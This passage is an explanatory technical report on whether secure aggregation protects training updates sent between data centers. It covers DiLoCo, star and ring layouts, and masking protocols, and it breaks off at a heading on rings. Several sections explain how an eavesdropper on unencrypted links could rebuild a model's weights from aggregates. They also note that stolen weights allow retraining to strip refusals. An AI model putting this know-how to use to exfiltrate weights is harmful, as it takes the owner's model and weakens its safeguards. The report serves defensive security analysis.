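# Secure aggregation and differential privacy as protections for training updates sent between sites

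## Training one model at several sites, and who could listen

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, in a long computation until the model predicts text well. Companies used to run that computation inside one building. The largest clusters now strain the power and cooling that one building can get, so Google, Cisco and Marvell are all pursuing links that join clusters in different regions, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*. A training run that spans several data centers has to keep sending intermediate results between them over lines that pass through places the owner does not guard, and someone who taps such a line might read those results.

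Federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data, has two standard defenses for training updates sent between sites. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the parties' contributions but not the individual ones. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can tell with confidence from the result whether any one record was in the data. Whether they help a company with several data centers depends on what it sends between them and whom it has reason to fear.

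### What the sites send

The usual way to spread training over several sites is data parallelism. Each site, meaning one data center or cluster that takes part in the run, holds a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. At every step a site runs a batch of text through its copy, measures the error, and computes a gradient: a list with one number per weight, which gives the direction and rate at which the error would grow if that weight grew. With n sites the run then averages the n gradients and moves the weights a small distance η against the average:

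g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n,  θ_new = θ − η·g

Every site applies the same average to the same weights θ, so all copies stay identical and the next step can begin. (Real runs use a more elaborate rule than this subtraction, but all sites still apply the same one.)

Gradients are slow to send between sites because they are so large. A gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, so with 12 billion weights at 16 bits each, it takes up 24 gigabytes. A line that carries 5 gigabits per second needs about 38 seconds to send it once. The computing for a training step may take only a second or so, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time if the sites exchanged gradients at every step.

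DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, gets around this by having the sites communicate less often. Each site trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimizer, and its copy of the model diverges from the others. The site then computes the difference Δᵢ = θ_start − θᵢ, where θ_start is its starting weights and θᵢ is its current weights. The run averages these differences and passes the average, as if it were a gradient, to a second, "outer" optimizer that produces the next common starting point. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later refinement, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which spreads out the traffic that DiLoCo sends all at once every H steps. Training also continues while a fragment is in transit.

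From here on, "update" means either the gradient of a single step or the weight change after many steps. The "aggregate" is the sum or average of all sites' updates, which the run applies to the shared weights.

The most detailed public account of such a run over long distances comes from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of machines across the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), puts the capacity between these four regions at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what existing connections between data centers can supply without building custom lines. Training was roughly as fast as with the same method and all the machines in one place. Ordinary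 data parallelism over the same lines was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

That last comparison makes the method look better than it should, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth, as a company planning a large run surely would. The paper itself calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". Its simulations give a better idea of how much bandwidth a company would need to reserve. For a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, with steps of one second, data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3, or 0.84 if the sites round each number in the update to 4 bits. A rich company can buy 198 gigabits per second, so a real link might still carry gradients sent at every step. But the lower-bandwidth method seems to sacrifice little quality. At 9 billion parameters, data parallelism averaged 67.8 on text benchmarks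 and 56.2 on tests with images, while Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 and 55.3.

Methods that reduce bandwidth enough to make training practical over ordinary connections also make it practical to record the traffic. A line running constantly at 198 gigabits per second carries about 2.1 petabytes a day, which is awkward to copy and store in secret. At 0.84 gigabits per second, it carries about 9 terabytes a day, which fits on one hard disk.

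### Stars and rings

How the sites combine their updates decides what each stretch of cable carries. The two common layouts are the star and the ring.

In a star layout, every site connects to one coordinator, a machine that collects the updates and sends back the aggregate or the new weights. This suits sites that cannot easily reach one another. Luo, Cai and colleagues chose it in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) for training across universities, whose firewalls tend to block incoming connections. Each site opens an outgoing connection to a coordinator in the cloud, sends its weight changes and downloads a fresh copy of the model. They tested this on two small models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama3-1B.

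Decoupled DiLoCo also has a star layout, at least on paper. Its coordinator, the "syncer", takes a fragment of weights from each group of machines, works out the combined change, and sends the new fragment back, so the weights themselves travel in both directions. Its experiments used 24 fragments and exchanged one per step. An eavesdropper on an unencrypted link between a site and the coordinator could therefore collect every fragment of the model in 24 steps, or two minutes at five seconds a step. The fragments would differ slightly in age, but that would hardly reduce their value to a thief.

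The syncer has one part for each group of machines, and these parts combine their data by all-reduce, a network operation that sums a vector across machines and gives every machine the result. If each part sits next to its own group, the weights travel only within the building, and the long-distance line carries updates and their sums. Two installations of the same software could therefore expose quite different data, depending on where their servers are.

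A ring has no coordinator. Each of n sites cuts its update into n pieces and passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to that piece and passes it on. After n − 1 rounds, every site holds one finished piece of the total. The finished pieces then travel around the ring for another n − 1 rounds, until every site has them all. Each site sends 2(n − 1)/n times the length of the update, which is 1.75 times the length for eight sites and equal to the length for two.

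An eavesdropper on a single link in a ring of eight sites first sees a raw piece of one site's update, then sums over two sites, three, and so on up to seven. In the second half of the operation, seven of the eight finished pieces of the aggregate cross the link. For the remaining piece, the eavesdropper already holds a sum that lacks only the receiving site's share. With only two sites, each sends half of its update raw and gets that half back with the other's numbers added, so anyone who reads both directions can subtract and recover both updates in full.

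Secure aggregation hides each site's update inside a sum, so it gives no protection when the sum contains only one update. In plain data parallelism, every site takes part in every step. Decoupled DiLoCo drops that requirement so that a broken machine cannot stall the others, and its coordinator can proceed with as few as one contributor. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this on a mix of faster and slower chips and found that, without a short waiting period, the coordinator usually had just one contributor at a time. They added the waiting period because model quality suffered without it, and it brought in many more contributors.

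When a group of machines restarts after a long failure, it copies the current weights and the optimizer's internal state from a healthy group. Together these are about three times the size of the model. A protocol that protects only updates would not protect this transfer, which is neither an update nor an aggregate.

### What an owner may want to hide

Most discussions of privacy start with the training records. An update is a function of the text that produced it, and sometimes that function is simple enough to reverse. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds a vector b, the gradient for b from a single record is some vector d, and each entry of the gradient for W is an entry of d times an entry of x. Dividing a row of W's gradient by the matching entry of d, if that entry is nonzero, gives x exactly. Averaging over a large batch mixes the inputs together, and a weight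 change after dozens of optimizer steps mixes them further, so recovering records from real updates is much harder. It is not impossible, though, and an owner with medical notes or private messages in the training data will want stronger protection.

A site may also want to hide its contribution as a whole. Its update can reveal what kind of data it has, how much, or how good, even if no single record can be recovered from it. A hospital might not want a rival to learn that it treats few patients with some disease. This concern applies only when there is someone to hide the information from. If one company distributes its data at random among its own data centers, the sites' updates look much alike, and no site has distinctive data to hide.

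The weights differ from the other data on the link because they are the product itself. Anyone who has them and knows the model's design can run the model without paying for the training, study it for weaknesses, or retrain it to remove its refusals. For a company at the frontier, they are probably the most valuable thing sent over the link. They can also leak without being sent, since someone who reads the aggregates, and knows the starting weights and how the run applies each aggregate, may be able to compute the weights as they change.

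### Whom the owner distrusts

Federated learning developed in response to the first two of these worries. Luo and colleagues define it by organizational boundaries, with several owners keeping their own data and exchanging model updates instead. They list secure aggregation among such a system's first-class concerns, which makes sense because the hospital does not fully trust the other hospitals or the coordinator, which may belong to a software company. The typical adversary is an endpoint that follows the protocol correctly but reads everything it receives. In ordinary federated learning that includes the model, because the parties are there to obtain a shared model.

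A company that trains at its own data centers has nearly the reverse problem. It owns all the sites and the coordinator, if there is one, so it doesn't need to hide one site's data from another. But it does not control the links between sites, which it may lease from a carrier. Its adversary is an eavesdropper, an outsider who reads traffic on a link but does not alter it or control a site. The eavesdropper should not learn anything from that traffic, especially the weights.

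| | Federated learning | One company, several sites |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Each party's own machines | All sites and the coordinator |
| Distrusted | The coordinator and the other parties | The link |
| Main thing to hide | Records and each party's contribution | The weights, then the records |
| Who may have the model | Usually every party | Nobody outside the company |

A company can be wrong to trust its endpoints. It may rent the building, an employee may copy files, or an intruder may already be inside a server. But anyone with access to a site has little need to intercept the link, because every site holds a full copy of the model. Any method of protecting the traffic therefore does almost nothing to stop them.

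The two situations are very different, even though their training methods are closely related. DiLoCo's split between an inner and an outer optimizer came out of research on federated learning, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge. The defenses developed for federated learning address the other column of the table, though a company that borrows the algorithm may well assume they carry over. Secure aggregation hides a site's update from the coordinator but gives the coordinator the sum. Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about the records behind it, so that other people can safely have the result. How much does either one hide from an outside adversary who is listening on the line and wants the model?

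## How secure aggregation masks each site's update

Secure aggregation for machine learning grew out of work on phone keyboards. Google wanted to train a next-word prediction model on people's typed messages without collecting them. Each phone would train the model on its own text and send back an update. But such a model commonly has weights that belong to a single word, and their gradient is nonzero only if that word occurs in the text, so anyone who holds one phone's update can tell which words its owner typed recently. The server needs only the sum of many phones' updates, which shows at most that somebody typed a word.

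*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the protocol that most later work extends or competes with. The protocol was designed for one server and hundreds or thousands of phones, but the same steps work if the phones are data centers and the server coordinates a training run.

### Masks that cancel

Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the coordinator adds up the updates.

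In a simple example, three sites, A, B and C, have single-number updates of 12, 30 and 25. A and B share the mask 47, A and C share 81, and B and C share 60. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the remainder after division by 100 is kept.

| Site | Update | Masks | Total | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 47 + 81 | 140 | 40 |
| B | 30 | − 47 + 60 | 43 | 43 |
| C | 25 | − 81 − 60 | −116 | 84 |

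The coordinator adds 40, 43 and 84, gets 167, and keeps 67. That is the true total, 12 + 30 + 25.

The coordinator can't learn anything about A's update from the 40 alone. A's two masks add up to 28 modulo 100, but every other total was equally likely, and for each possible update from 0 to 99 exactly one total would have produced 40. *SoK*, a survey of secure aggregation for federated learning (Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, 2023), classes masking as a one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computing can break as long as nobody uses a key twice. If A reused its 28 in the next step and sent 45, the coordinator would know that A's update had grown by 5.

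Each mask has to be as long as the update it hides. An earlier and shorter paper, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), first describes pairs of users exchanging whole random vectors, then replaces each vector with a short random seed. Both sites in a pair use a pseudorandom generator to stretch their shared seed into the same long mask, which looks random to anyone without the seed.

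### When a site drops out

Phones often lose their connection, and the scheme so far cannot handle that. Suppose C agrees on its masks and then drops out. The coordinator has 40 from A and 43 from B, which add up to 83, but their updates add up to 42. The totals differ because the masks A and B share with C have not cancelled. A and B therefore reveal those two masks, and the coordinator computes 83 − 81 − 60 = −58, which is 42 modulo 100.

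Now C's message, which was only delayed, arrives. The coordinator already knows both of C's masks, so it adds 81 and 60 back to the 84, gets 225, and recovers C's update, 25. This exposes C's update even though nobody cheated. A dishonest coordinator could deliberately expose any site's update in the same way by claiming that the site had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues fix this with a second kind of mask. Every site also adds a random number, the self-mask, which it does not share with any single partner. If C's self-mask is 9, C sends 93 instead of 84. A coordinator that removes the pairwise masks gets 34, which does not reveal C's value without the 9. To finish the sum, the coordinator needs one secret about each site: the self-mask if the site's message arrived, or the pairwise masks if it did not. The other sites hold pieces of both secrets, and an honest site never hands over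 its pieces of both for the same site.

### The protocol round by round

All messages go through the coordinator. Before the run starts, the sites fix a threshold t, the number of sites that must stay to the end.

The first round is key agreement. Every site generates two Diffie-Hellman key pairs and sends the public keys to the coordinator, which passes the full list to everyone. To agree on a shared secret, one site picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, another picks b and publishes gᵇ, and each raises the other's public value to its own secret power. Both get gᵃᵇ, which, in a suitable mathematical group, someone who has seen only gᵃ and gᵇ cannot feasibly compute. The sites use one key pair to produce the seeds for the pairwise masks and the other to encrypt messages to each other, so that the coordinator can forward the messages but not read them.

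Each site u then picks a random seed bᵤ for its self-mask and uses Shamir's secret sharing to split the seed into n shares, one per site. Any t shares are enough to recover the seed, but t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. (The seed is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree t − 1, and each share is another point on the curve.) The site splits its secret masking key in the same way, encrypts each share for the site that will hold it, and sends the encrypted shares to the coordinator to forward.

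In the third round the sites upload. Write xᵤ for the update of site u, sᵤᵥ for the seed that u and v share, and PRG for the pseudorandom generator. Site u sends

yᵤ = xᵤ + PRG(bᵤ) + Σ_{v>u} PRG(sᵤᵥ) − Σ_{v<u} PRG(sᵤᵥ)  (mod R)

The second term is the self-mask. The two sums are the pairwise masks. Each site adds the masks it shares with later-numbered sites and subtracts those it shares with earlier ones, so each mask is added once and subtracted once.

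In the last round, unmasking, the coordinator announces which sites' uploads arrived. Each remaining site sends back its shares of bᵥ for every site v that uploaded, and its shares of the masking key for every site that dropped out after sharing its keys. The coordinator needs at least t responses to rebuild those secrets, regenerate the leftover masks and subtract them to get the sum. If the sites suspect the coordinator of lying about dropouts, they add a round before unmasking in which they sign the list of surviving sites and check that everyone received the same list.

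Once the coordinator has rebuilt a site's masking key, it can compute every pairwise mask the site made with that key. The key is therefore no longer safe to reuse, and the sites repeat the whole setup for the next sum.

### From real numbers to integers

An update consists of real numbers, many of them tiny and about half of them negative. These masks need a finite set of values, because no one can draw a number uniformly from all the reals. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic also rounds after every addition, so large masks would not cancel exactly. The sites therefore convert every entry to an integer between 0 and R − 1.

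*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to convert an update's entries to integers. An engineer picks a range from −c to c. Each site clips its entries to that range, places κ evenly spaced levels across it, and replaces each entry with the number of its level. The levels are 2c/(κ − 1) apart, which is about 0.00003 with c = 1 and 16 bits, so two entries that differ by 0.00001 will often become the same integer. A floating-point format with the same number of bits has much finer steps near zero, which suits a vector with a few large entries and very many small ones.

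Choosing c is difficult because a narrow range distorts the large entries and a wide one makes the steps coarse for all the others. The right range also differs between layers and changes during training, and the engineer sees only the sum of the already clipped updates. The 2019 paper proposes letting entries wrap around modulo R instead of clipping them, since only the total has to fit. Each device first applies the same random rotation to its vector, which makes the entries of the total follow a bell curve. The server can estimate from the curve's shape how much has wrapped around, and it adjusts the step size for the next round. In a test with small images and 8-bit sums, settings that made wraparound extremely rare reduced accuracy because the steps became too coarse.

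Secure aggregation needs a convention for representing negative numbers. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for private statistics that runs on secure aggregation, scales each value, truncates it to an integer and represents negative integers with numbers at the top of the range. Modulo 100, for example, −3 becomes 97. The program stops with an error if a value does not fit, since the result would otherwise be wrong.

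The modulus R must also be larger than the largest possible total. The example with three sites works modulo 100 only because its total, 67, is less than 100. If each of n sites can send any of R_U different values, R must be at least n(R_U − 1) + 1, so each entry needs about log₂ n extra bits. *Source code for flwr.server.workflow.secure_aggregation.secagg_workflow*, part of the widely available federated learning framework Flower, sets a default clipping range of 8, about 4.2 million levels and a modulus of 2³². These defaults give steps of about 0.000004 and room for a thousand participants, at 32 bits per weight.

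It may be possible to avoid the finite field. *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) puts the values on a torus, where real numbers wrap around like angles on a circle and a uniform mask exists. In tests with a fixed group of organizations that all took part in every round, the method performed nearly as well as averaging without protection and better than the finite-field version. With either method, any loss of accuracy from secure aggregation comes from converting the values, because the masks cancel out in the sum.

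### What the coordinator learns, and what an outsider sees

Bonawitz and colleagues first prove their guarantee for "honest but curious" parties, the adversary usually assumed in federated learning. If the coordinator and fewer than t sites pool everything they have seen, they learn nothing about the other sites' updates except the sum of those updates. If fewer than t sites upload, they do not learn the sum either.

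"Nothing" has an exact meaning here. The proof constructs a simulator, a program that gets only that sum and the colluding sites' own data, and produces a fake record of the whole exchange. No efficient test can tell the fake record from the real one, so whatever the coordinator could work out from the real messages, it could also have worked out from the sum and the colluding sites' data. The guarantee is weaker than the one-time pad's because it depends on Diffie-Hellman being hard to break, but the difference matters little in practice if the keys are sound.

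The threshold has to be higher against a coordinator that lies. With eight sites, t = 5 is enough if the coordinator acts alone, and t = 6 is enough if up to two sites collude with it. These minimums matter most when the sites have different owners.

The theorem does not cover outside eavesdroppers. Bonawitz and colleagues instead assume that, before the first round, every user has "a private authenticated channel with the server". Private means that nobody else can read the traffic, and authenticated means that nobody else can alter it or pose as one of the parties. Later designs rely on the same assumption. *LightSecAgg* (He and colleagues, 2021) states it in a footnote and adds that earlier protocols relied on it too, and *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) includes it in its description of the network.

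The masks can't replace that encrypted channel. If the sites sent everything in the clear, someone tapping the coordinator's connection could read the same messages as the coordinator: the public keys, the masked updates, and the shares sent during unmasking. The eavesdropper could then compute the sum as the coordinator does, which is enough to track the model's weights. Someone tapping a single site's connection would not get enough shares to do this, but could still read the result the coordinator sends back to that site.

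An eavesdropper on an encrypted channel sees only ciphertext, whether or not the updates are masked. Masking would help against the eavesdropper only if the encryption failed, and then it would hide only what each site contributed, which hardly matters to a company that owns all its sites.

### What it costs with phones

Most of the traffic is the update itself. For n users and an update with m entries, and with keys and shares of 256 bits each, one user's traffic in bits comes to

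256·(7n − 4) + m·⌈log₂ R⌉

The first part covers the keys and shares, and the second covers the masked update. With 1,024 users and about a million 16-bit entries, the total is 1.73 times the data needed to send the update unprotected. With 16,384 users the factor rises to 3.62, but it drops to 1.98 if the update has about 17 million entries, because the keys and shares do not grow with the model.

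The 2019 paper points out that the overhead in the first of these cases comes mainly from the extra bits needed to hold the sum, not from the keys. A total over 1,024 users needs ten extra bits per entry, which alone increases the update's size by a factor of 1.625. This factor grows as the updates get more compact. If each entry is a single bit, the sum still needs 11 bits per entry.

Computing time goes almost entirely into stretching seeds into masks. In the 2017 tests, on a single thread of a workstation and with updates of only 100,000 entries, a user spent 0.85 seconds when there were 500 users and 1.7 seconds when there were 1,000. The server's time depended heavily on dropouts:

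| Users | Dropped out | Server time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | none | 2.0 seconds |
| 500 | 10% | 62 seconds |
| 500 | 30% | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | none | 4.9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10% | 181 seconds |
| 1,000 | 30% | 414 seconds |

The jump comes from the recovery step. The server regenerates one self-mask for each user who stays, but for each user who leaves, it regenerates the pairwise masks with every user who stayed. These tests assumed the worst case, in which users leave after sharing their keys but before uploading.

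Bonawitz and colleagues also ran the protocol between machines in geographically separate data centers, though with the same tiny updates. With 1,000 clients, the server took 28 seconds to produce a sum, and each client sent and received 1.15 megabytes.

### What later protocols changed

Later protocols have mostly tried to reduce the overhead that grows with the number of users. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the protocol known as SecAgg+, in which each user shares masks with a few randomly chosen neighbors instead of with every other user. The number of neighbors grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, so SecAgg+ can handle a billion users with the same per-user overhead that the 2017 protocol had with a thousand. Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols* lists SecAgg+ and the 2017 protocol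 as the two protocols that the framework offers.

LightSecAgg replaces pairwise masks with a single mask z for each user. Before uploading, each user sends an encoded piece of its mask to every other user. In So and colleagues' three-user example, user 2 receives 2z + r and user 3 receives z + r, where r is a further random vector that hides z. If user 1 drops out, users 2 and 3 each add up the pieces they hold for the two survivors and send the totals to the server. The server subtracts one total from the other, which cancels the r's and leaves the sum of the survivors' masks, which the server has to remove. The server does this once, however many users have dropped out. In experiments with up to 200 users and models of up to 5.3 million weights, So and colleagues report speedups of 8.5 to 12.7 times over the 2017 protocol and 2.9 to 4.4 times over SecAgg+.

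Training needs thousands of sums, and the 2017 protocol sets up new keys for each. Flamingo needs only one setup, after which users derive fresh masks for each round from lasting secrets. They upload in a single step and can then leave, while a small group of "decryptors" helps the server remove the masks. Ma and colleagues found Flamingo three times as fast as SecAgg+ over ten sums. Training a small network to recognize handwritten characters took about 40 minutes instead of roughly three and a half hours. Li, Lin and colleagues built a similar framework, LERNA, for repeated sums over the same set of participants. A few fixed data centers fit that description, although most of this work was again done with phones in mind.

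The newest designs try to let users send one message and then go offline. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for users to wait for one another. It relies on a committee to check that the server added correctly, and *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce that committee's work. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the traffic between server and committee constant, regardless of the number of users or the length of the update. With 1,024 users, the server sends the committee less than 1/100 as much data as in Flamingo and Willow, and the committee sends back less than 1/300 as much. *DisAgg*, from the 2026 MLSys conference, has a small committee do the adding. Each user splits its update into shares for the committee's members, who return only sums of shares. With 100,000 users and updates of 100,000 entries,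 it ran 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier protocol.

*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) derives lower bounds on the randomness and communication that secure aggregation protocols need when users drop out. It also gives a scheme that adapts to the actual dropouts and, in almost all cases, removes the masks with the least possible communication.

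Google has used two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that adoption was limited because phones had to stay online through several rounds. The replacement it describes needs one message from each phone. Its first announced use is collecting statistics on how well Android's safety features work, which involves far smaller vectors than the weights of a language model.

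### Eight data centers and 100 billion weights

Ma and colleagues report that federated learning typically involves 50 to 5,000 participants per round and updates with 1,000 to 500,000 entries. A run with eight sites and 100 billion weights has far fewer participants, and its updates are at least 200,000 times as long. Nearly all the later improvements are for runs with many participants and short updates.

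With n = 8, the keys and shares in the 2017 protocol take up about 1.7 kilobytes per site, which is negligible next to a 200-gigabyte update. Each entry also needs three more bits to leave room for the total, 19 instead of 16, which raises the upload by 19 percent to about 238 gigabytes. The sites could avoid this increase by rounding their entries to 13 bits. As the 2019 paper would predict, the percentage increase is larger for compact updates, which are meant to save bandwidth. If each entry takes one of 16 evenly spaced levels, it needs 4 bits without masks and 7 with them, so traffic rises by 75 percent.

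Each site also needs computing time to generate eight masks, seven pairwise and one of its own, with 100 billion entries each. At the speed of the 2017 prototype, about 72 million entries per second, a single thread would need about three hours. But the work splits perfectly among processors, and 30 such threads would finish in the time a 5-gigabit line takes to send the update. That is a small load for a data center. If one site drops out, the coordinator has to generate 14 masks instead of 8, a far smaller increase than dropouts cause with hundreds of phones.

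SecAgg+ can save little here, because with only eight sites, each has few others to leave out. LightSecAgg is worse here than the protocol it improves on, because its mask pieces grow with the model. The strongest setting that So and colleagues discuss protects against half of the participants colluding and nearly half dropping out. At that setting, each of the eight sites would have to send seven times the length of its update in mask pieces alone, or about 1.7 terabytes, in place of the 1.7 kilobytes of keys and shares. Even a setting that allows for just one colluding site and one dropout more than doubles the upload. Dividing updates among a committee, as in DisAgg, has a similar drawback, since in plain secret sharing each share is as long as the update.

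A company that doesn't trust its own coordinator can't safely leave out the self-masks and the recovery step, even though data centers rarely drop out in the middle of an exchange. If the company instead restarts the sum without any site that fails, the old leak returns in another form. Suppose C seems to have failed, and A and B repeat the sum with new masks, so the coordinator learns that their total is 42. If C's message from the first attempt then arrives, it completes the first sum, 67, and the coordinator can subtract 42 to get C's update, 25.

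Delay is a more serious problem than traffic. The sites can agree on keys while they train, as So and colleagues have them do in all three protocols they compare, but unmasking has to wait until the uploads are in. It then takes one more exchange of messages with the coordinator, which adds perhaps a tenth of a second across a continent. That noticeably slows a run that exchanges gradients every second, but it is trivial for a run that exchanges weight changes in the background.

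Pairwise masks also require the sites to know in advance whose updates the coordinator will add together. Both the 2017 protocol and SecAgg+ fail for this reason when participants send updates at their own pace, as So and colleagues show. The threshold is also an obstacle for Decoupled DiLoCo, which is built not to wait for slow sites. With a threshold of five sites out of eight, its coordinator would have to wait for the fifth site at every exchange, however slow that site was.

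## Why the sum of the updates is enough to follow the weights

Secure aggregation gives the coordinator the sum of the updates, which is all the coordinator needs from the sites to compute the new weights. An eavesdropper who reads the sums can therefore do the same calculation and keep a copy of the model.

### From the aggregates to the weights

Under the simplest update rule, each step moves the weights a distance η against the average gradient g. After T steps the weights are

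θ_T = θ₀ − η·(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

The only information this formula uses from the sites is their average gradient, so two runs that start from the same weights and have the same averages at every step end with the same model, even if the individual sites' gradients differ. Bonawitz and colleagues built their protocol on this fact. Each phone sends its number of records and its gradient multiplied by that number, and the server only divides the sum of the multiplied gradients by the total number of records.

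Real optimizers also have a memory. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps a running average m of past gradients and another, v, of their squares. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write its rule as

θ_t = (1 − ηλ)·θ_{t−1} − η·m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Here m̂ and v̂ are the two averages, corrected for having started at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight decay λ pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. In a run that exchanges gradients at every step, both averages are built entirely from aggregates, so anyone who has read all the aggregates can compute them. The same is true of the momentum in DiLoCo's outer optimizer, which is a sum of past aggregates that gives older ones less weight. The sites' inner optimizers keep their own state, but it affects the shared weights only through the updates. If the sites add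 noise for privacy, it becomes part of the aggregate, and an eavesdropper applies it just as the sites do.

The merging rule in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* is not a plain average, but it can still be computed from sums. Updates from different sites turned out to be nearly perpendicular, so averaging n of them gives a vector shorter than each by a factor of about √n. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the updates' lengths and directions separately, then multiplies the two results. A masked version could add up the lengths and the directions under separate masks, and anyone who read both totals could finish the merge.

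Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Checkmate*, turned this argument into a working system for a harmless purpose, backing up a model during training. Training runs regularly save copies of the model in case a machine fails, and saving takes time. Checkmate instead has a network switch copy the finished gradients to separate "shadow" servers, which start from the same weights and apply the same optimizer steps. The shadow servers have no GPUs and never receive the training data. In a test with an image model on four training machines and one shadow server, all weights and optimizer states matched to the eighth decimal place after every step. In another test, the researchers interrupted training at every second step and restored the model from the shadow server, and the training loss followed the same curve as in an uninterrupted run.

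Keeping up with training takes little compute, because most of the compute in training goes into the gradients. One server with 28 processor cores applied a step to a model with 6.7 billion weights in about half a second, while the GPUs took more than two seconds to produce that step. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that keeping up with Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 GPUs, would take 166,000 server-hours, or 128 servers running for 54 days.

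A thief would have a harder time than Checkmate did, because Checkmate's training machines tag the finished gradients so that the switch can recognize them, and its network is set up to lose no packets. The thief would have to record everything and sort it out afterward. But the common communication software sends its data in a predictable order, which the shadow servers use to match the numbers to layers. A thief who knows the software and the model's design could do the same.

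### Two weights, three sites, two steps

Suppose a model has two weights, which start at (5, 4), and the learning rate η is 0.1. Sites A, B and C compute gradients, mask them modulo 100 and upload them. In the first step, A and B share the mask (47, 12), A and C share (81, 50), and B and C share (60, 33). In the second step, they use new masks.

| Step | Site | Gradient | Masked upload |
|---|---|---|---|
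| 1 | A | (3, −2) | (31, 60) |
| 1 | B | (1, 4) | (14, 25) |
| 1 | C | (2, 1) | (61, 18) |
| 1 | Sum | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| 2 | A | (1, 2) | (28, 81) |
| 2 | B | (−4, 0) | (81, 71) |
| 2 | C | (0, 4) | (88, 54) |
| 2 | Sum | (−3, 6) | (97, 6) |

The 97 in the last row stands for −3. An eavesdropper who learns only the two sums divides them by three and gets the average gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 2). The eavesdropper can then work out that the weights went from (5, 4) to (4.8, 3.9) and then to (4.9, 3.7), which matches the weights the sites have.

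The eavesdropper can't tell who contributed what. If A had sent (6, 3) in the first step and the others nothing, the sum and the new weights would have been the same.

### Listening in on a star

Suppose the sites mask their updates but leave the links unencrypted. This breaks an assumption of the protocols, but it is plausible. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) reports that programs running across many machines usually exchange data either unencrypted or with end-to-end encryption. One reason to leave encryption off is that some network switches can add up vectors in transit, which saves time but requires them to read the numbers.

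In a star, the masks protect updates only on the way to the coordinator. The coordinator removes the masks and sends every site a result it can use, so an eavesdropper needs to read only one link. The eavesdropper has to apply the update rule if the coordinator returns the aggregate, but has nothing left to compute if it returns new weights. Sites in Decoupled DiLoCo overwrite their own weights with each fragment that arrives, so training continues from exactly the numbers sent over the link. Blending the old and new values was also tested, but overwriting worked best with many sites. *Learner-Private Convex Optimization* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2021) singles out this broadcast as a way to steal a model from federated learning, and treats it as a separate problem from protecting the people who supply the data.

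If the coordinator encrypted its replies but the sites did not encrypt their uploads, an eavesdropper would have to work from the masked uploads. When the sites use only pairwise masks, the uploads add up to the aggregate, as the table shows. The eavesdropper needs every upload, and so has to tap either every site's link or the coordinator's own connection. Without A's upload, for example, the other two add up to a number that looks random.

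With self-masks, adding the uploads no longer gives the sum of the updates. Say A, B and C also add 9, 20 and 50 to their first coordinates in step 1. Their uploads become 40, 34 and 11, which add up to 85 instead of 6. The eavesdropper can't recover the 6 until the unmasking round. The sites then decrypt the shares they hold before returning them, as *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) describes, so anyone listening on the coordinator's connection can rebuild the self-masks, subtract their total of 79 and get 6.

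Self-masks therefore delay this eavesdropper from reading the sum by one exchange of messages, and a dropout changes little. In a three-user example in *Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Quantization in Federated Learning* (2020), the server has to rebuild four masks when user 1 drops out, but all the shares it needs travel over the same connection.

Some designs have no coordinator to reply or remove masks. *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol called CESAR, in which every participant averages what its neighbors send. Each sender uses a separate set of masks for each recipient, and the masks cancel when that recipient, or anyone who taps all the links into it, adds up the messages. Because CESAR's participants send their weights instead of updates, such an eavesdropper gets an average of the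 neighbors' models without needing to know where training started. That average would be incomplete in any one round, because participants save bandwidth by sending only selected weights. Biswas and colleagues assume encrypted channels and state that protecting the aggregated model is outside the scope of secure aggregation.

### Listening in on a ring

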